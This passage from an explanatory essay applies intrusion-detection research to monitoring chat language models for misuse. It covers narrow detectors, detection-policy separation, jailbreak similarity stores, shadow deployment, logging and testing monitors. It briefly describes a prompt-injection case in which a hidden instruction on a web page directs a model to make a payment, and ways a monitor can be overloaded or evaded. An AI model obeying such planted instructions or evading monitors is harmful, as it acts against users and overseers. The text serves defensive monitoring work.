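If user names average 8 characters with a standard deviation of 2, a name of 14 characters gets a probability of 0.11, and one of 300 characters gets about 0.00005. These probabilities come from Chebyshev's inequality, which also underlies Denning's test. The inequality is loose enough that only obvious outliers look suspicious. The detector scores each value separately, so an attacker cannot hide a malicious value among many normal ones. It raises an alarm when a score is more than 10% above the highest score in training.

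Kruegel and Vigna ran the detector on the logs of three web servers and treated every alarm as false.

| Web server | Period | Requests analysed | False positive rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 hour | 490,704 | 0.042% | 4,944 |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | 297 days | 4,617 | 0.065% | 0.01 |
| Technical University, Vienna | 80 days | 713,500 | 0.021% | 1.89 |

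They then added 11 published exploits to the Vienna log. The Code Red worm attacks only Microsoft's web server, which none of the three sites used, so they set up a Microsoft server and added the worm to its log. The detector caught all 12 attacks without any manual tuning, though none of its tests caught every kind of attack on its own. Catching 12 out of 12 is still consistent with a true detection rate as low as 78%, and nobody had tried to disguise these attacks from the detector.

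Nearly half of the false alarms at Google came from unusual search terms, such as long web addresses pasted into the search box. The search box is the field most like a chatbot because it accepts almost anything. The narrow design works because most other fields allow only a limited range of input.

### One target instead of "harmful chats"

A provider can restrict what each monitor looks for, even though users can type anything. The table compares a broad target with a specific one.

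| | "Detect harmful chats" | "Detect replies with working steps for making a listed nerve agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Everywhere | The chat model's replies |
| What the harm requires | Differs for every harm | Ingredients, quantities and steps |
| Harmless texts to test | Almost any subject | Pesticide chemistry, safety manuals, histories of chemical weapons |
| What a reviewer checks | Whether the chat is harmful in any way | Whether the steps are there and would work |
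| Known gaps | Hard to list | Other poisons, steps spread over several accounts |

*Ruling the Unruly*, a study of a commercial security centre, provides the best measurements of the value of narrow rules. Among 81 rules for one type of attack, those that matched the attack itself each raised about 0.1 unnecessary alarms a day, compared with about 0.5 for those that matched a stand-in, such as the name of a program that attackers often use. The size of the difference is uncertain because only six rules used a stand-in.

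An embedding-based monitor uses the topic of a conversation as a stand-in of this kind. Most people who discuss nerve agents are not trying to make them.

A provider needs many narrow monitors, and their false alarms add up. Ten monitors that each flag 0.01% of harmless conversations could raise 10,000 false alarms a day at the invented chat service. The provider has to choose which harms to monitor and accept less protection against the others.

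### Keep detection apart from policy

Bro's event engine identifies what happened on the network, and the site's own scripts determine what to do about it. Paxson separated the two because his laboratory often needed to change how it filtered, inspected and responded to different kinds of traffic. Building those choices into the engine would have made every change slow and error-prone. Zeek's published slides from a later keynote still show the same two layers, with additions that spread the work over many machines. The design has lasted, but it may not be the reason Bro survived.

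A conversation monitor can work in the same way. The detector might report that a reply contains steps for making a toxin, with a score of 0.93. A separate policy could then block the reply for an anonymous user and allow it for a verified laboratory. The provider can change that policy without retraining the detector. If it had trained a classifier directly on "allowed" and "forbidden" conversations, it would need new labels and a new classifier whenever the policy changed. The separation is never complete, because the people who label the training data still have to decide what counts as steps for making a toxin.

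*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco runs its monitors for business customers. The paper considers a change to the policy, the logic that combines detectors, to be as risky as a new model, because either can suddenly block requests that used to get through.

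### Share attacks, add rules quickly and delete them slowly

Shared rules let one victim's analysis protect others, as when Snort users had rules for a new exploit within hours. *Ruling the Unruly* shows the value of new rules at a security centre that reported 42 incidents at two customers over 390 days. Rules at most a week old helped detect seven of these incidents, and only those rules detected four of the seven.

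Old rules were also useful. Ten incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One rule, last updated in 2014, was written to detect the machine-generated domain names used by a malicious program called Zeus. It caught a different malicious program that generated names in a similar way.

The centre had about 290,000 rules, and most never fired. A text rule that never fires does little harm, but every entry in a similarity store can match harmless messages. If a store has 10,000 entries and each matches one harmless message in 100 million, its false positive rate is about 0.01%. A provider can therefore keep old jailbreaks in the store as long as each entry matches very few harmless messages.

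Shared rules also need local additions. Vermeer and van Eeten found that only 1.2% of the alerts they studied merited closer investigation. They recommend that security centres add their own rules to the ones they buy and make rules as specific as possible.

Cisco applies much of this to language models. Every night, its system collects new research papers and security reports, and gives each a priority of up to 5:

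*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*)/3.

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the affected models and *S* the credibility of the source. *E* combines how easily attackers could use the technique with how easily Cisco could build a defence. A report with *T* = 5, *M* = 4, *S* = 2 and *E* = 4 scores 3.7. High-scoring reports go to an analyst, who can have a language model draft a summary. A person then writes a text pattern that blocks the attack while Cisco generates training examples and retrains its learned detectors.

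Swanda and colleagues say that customer use has validated the system, but they give no figures for how quickly it responds or how many attacks it stops. They set the weights in the formula by judgement.

Providers that want to share jailbreaks have to exchange the texts, because embeddings from different encoders can't be compared. They should first remove the user's own request and personal details. A published account of chatbot misuse can warn other providers, but they can't add it to a similarity store unless it includes the prompts.

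### Try new rules on live traffic before they can block

People who write detection rules see only a few examples of the attack and of harmless traffic. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) tested how well such rules work on other examples. Participants, mostly students, wrote 3,146 valid rules for four scenarios. They could see how each rule did on a few tests, while the researchers also ran hidden tests that included newer or rarer examples. Participants had trouble writing rules that also did well on the hidden tests. Experience made surprisingly little difference, although only three experts from the partner security centre took part.

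Operators test a new rule on stored harmless traffic and then introduce it gradually. In *Ruling the Unruly*, a security centre ran rewritten versions of its noisiest rules beside the originals for 27 days. The new versions raised 167,245 fewer alarms, a 98% reduction. But earlier data suggested that only about three incidents would occur in that time, so the trial could show little about missed attacks. The researchers therefore tested detection on a public data set, where the new rules caught the same successful attacks as the originals.

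Providers of chat models use a similar method called shadow deployment, in which a new detector scores live traffic but cannot block anything. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* this way, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three refusals, too few for a reliable estimate. Shadow deployment can't show how attackers will respond to the new detector, because they don't yet notice any change.

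Cisco first runs a new text pattern on all its stored prompts and compares the results with those of the old patterns. It then tests the complete system and releases the pattern to customers gradually. A new model goes through a longer process, including shadow deployment, which takes days to weeks. Cisco leaves the old version in place, so it can switch back immediately.

Swanda and colleagues cite past accidents at security companies, including a CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. That update caused crashes rather than false alarms, but a trial on a few computers could have revealed either problem.

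Trial runs delay protection when updates are needed quickly. Cisco compromises by giving text patterns a shorter trial, because their effects are easier to predict. A single jailbreak added to a similarity store can have a shorter trial for the same reason.

### Keep logs for the attacks nobody noticed

When a detector misses an attack, there is no alarm to investigate. Paxson's laboratory searched its traffic logs after every break-in, sometimes going back several months, to find out what the intruder had done. Bro recorded whole packets if it had analysed their contents, only the headers if it had used just those, and nothing from packets it had not processed.

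For applications built on language models, Zhang and colleagues propose logging evidence at each step, including the documents the model retrieves and the output of its tools. In one example, a product-review page contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. If the log contains a fingerprint of every page the model retrieved, an investigator can find the other conversations that used the same page. Zhang and colleagues argue for this kind of logging in a position paper and do not measure its benefit.

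Good logs also allow operators to raise fewer alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* examined nine rules for a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program. Rules that limited repeated alarms raised about 99% fewer unnecessary ones. Analysts lose little, because they can find the repetitions in the logs. A chat provider could raise one alarm per account per day and let the reviewer look up the rest.

The provider should record the detector's version, score and threshold with each decision, or it won't be able to work out later why a message got through. To limit the loss of privacy, it can follow Bro's approach and keep the full text of suspicious conversations for longer, while keeping only basic records of the others.

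### Match the response to the evidence and the harm

In a talk that Staub (2000) transcribed, Paxson said that Bro's role was to detect attackers and shut them down, automatically or manually. But his laboratory could block sparingly because it did unclassified research and usually lost only time in a break-in. He acknowledged that other sites might have different priorities.

The break-even formula for acting on alarms shows why one response does not suit every alarm. Suppose preventing a harm is worth 1,000 units, rerouting a harmless user to a weaker model does 1 unit of damage, and suspending one does 500. If both responses prevent the harm, rerouting is worthwhile when at least 0.1% of alarms are correct, but suspending is worthwhile only when at least 33% are. At the invented chat service, 8.7% of alarms are correct, so the provider should reroute the user and look for more evidence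 before suspending anyone.

Attackers can also turn automatic responses against other people. A network attacker can forge an innocent machine's address so that the defender blocks that machine. Somebody could hide a jailbreak in a web page, and a user who asked a chatbot to summarise the page would trigger the alarm. The provider can safely refuse to process the page, but it should not suspend the user on that evidence.

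### Have people who know the system attack it

Testers should know at least as much about a monitor as attackers may eventually learn. They should see its rules and thresholds and watch its alarms while trying not to trigger them. They also need to repeat the tests after major changes, since an attack that failed against the old version may succeed against the new one.

Testers should check whether the monitor can be overloaded, as well as whether it classifies conversations correctly. Bro could miss an attack if traffic arrived too fast for it to process. Paxson argued that a traffic surge during a break-in couldn't be dismissed as unlikely, because an attacker could cause both. A conversation monitor has the same weakness if the provider lets messages through whenever the monitor takes too long. Testers can check for this by sending very long messages or many messages at once.

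### What operators gave up

Operators have largely stopped treating a general anomaly detector as a complete defence. Even Kruegel and Vigna recommended theirs as an addition to signatures. In a follow-up, *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks*, Robertson, Vigna and colleagues acknowledged that anomaly detectors were known for raising many false alarms and giving little or no information about the type of attack. *Alert Alchemy*, for which Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals about how they manage detection rules, still describes signature systems as central to network defence.

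Repairing a noisy detection rule is more useful than switching it off, but the practice never became common. According to Teuwen and colleagues, security centres usually switch off a noisy rule they have bought, and seldom use reports of false alarms to improve it. Switching the rule off also removes its protection, whereas the rewritten rules in *Ruling the Unruly* kept most of it. A chat provider can more easily repair its rules, because it often employs both the reviewers and the people who build the detectors.

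Unusual activity is still useful as supporting evidence. The security centre in *Ruling the Unruly* labelled about 9,000 of its rules "informational", meaning their alarms do not start an investigation but can help an analyst with one already under way. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging how far each message's embedding lies from those of ordinary messages. A reviewer can then use this distance to help decide about an existing alarm, without another alarm being added to the queue.
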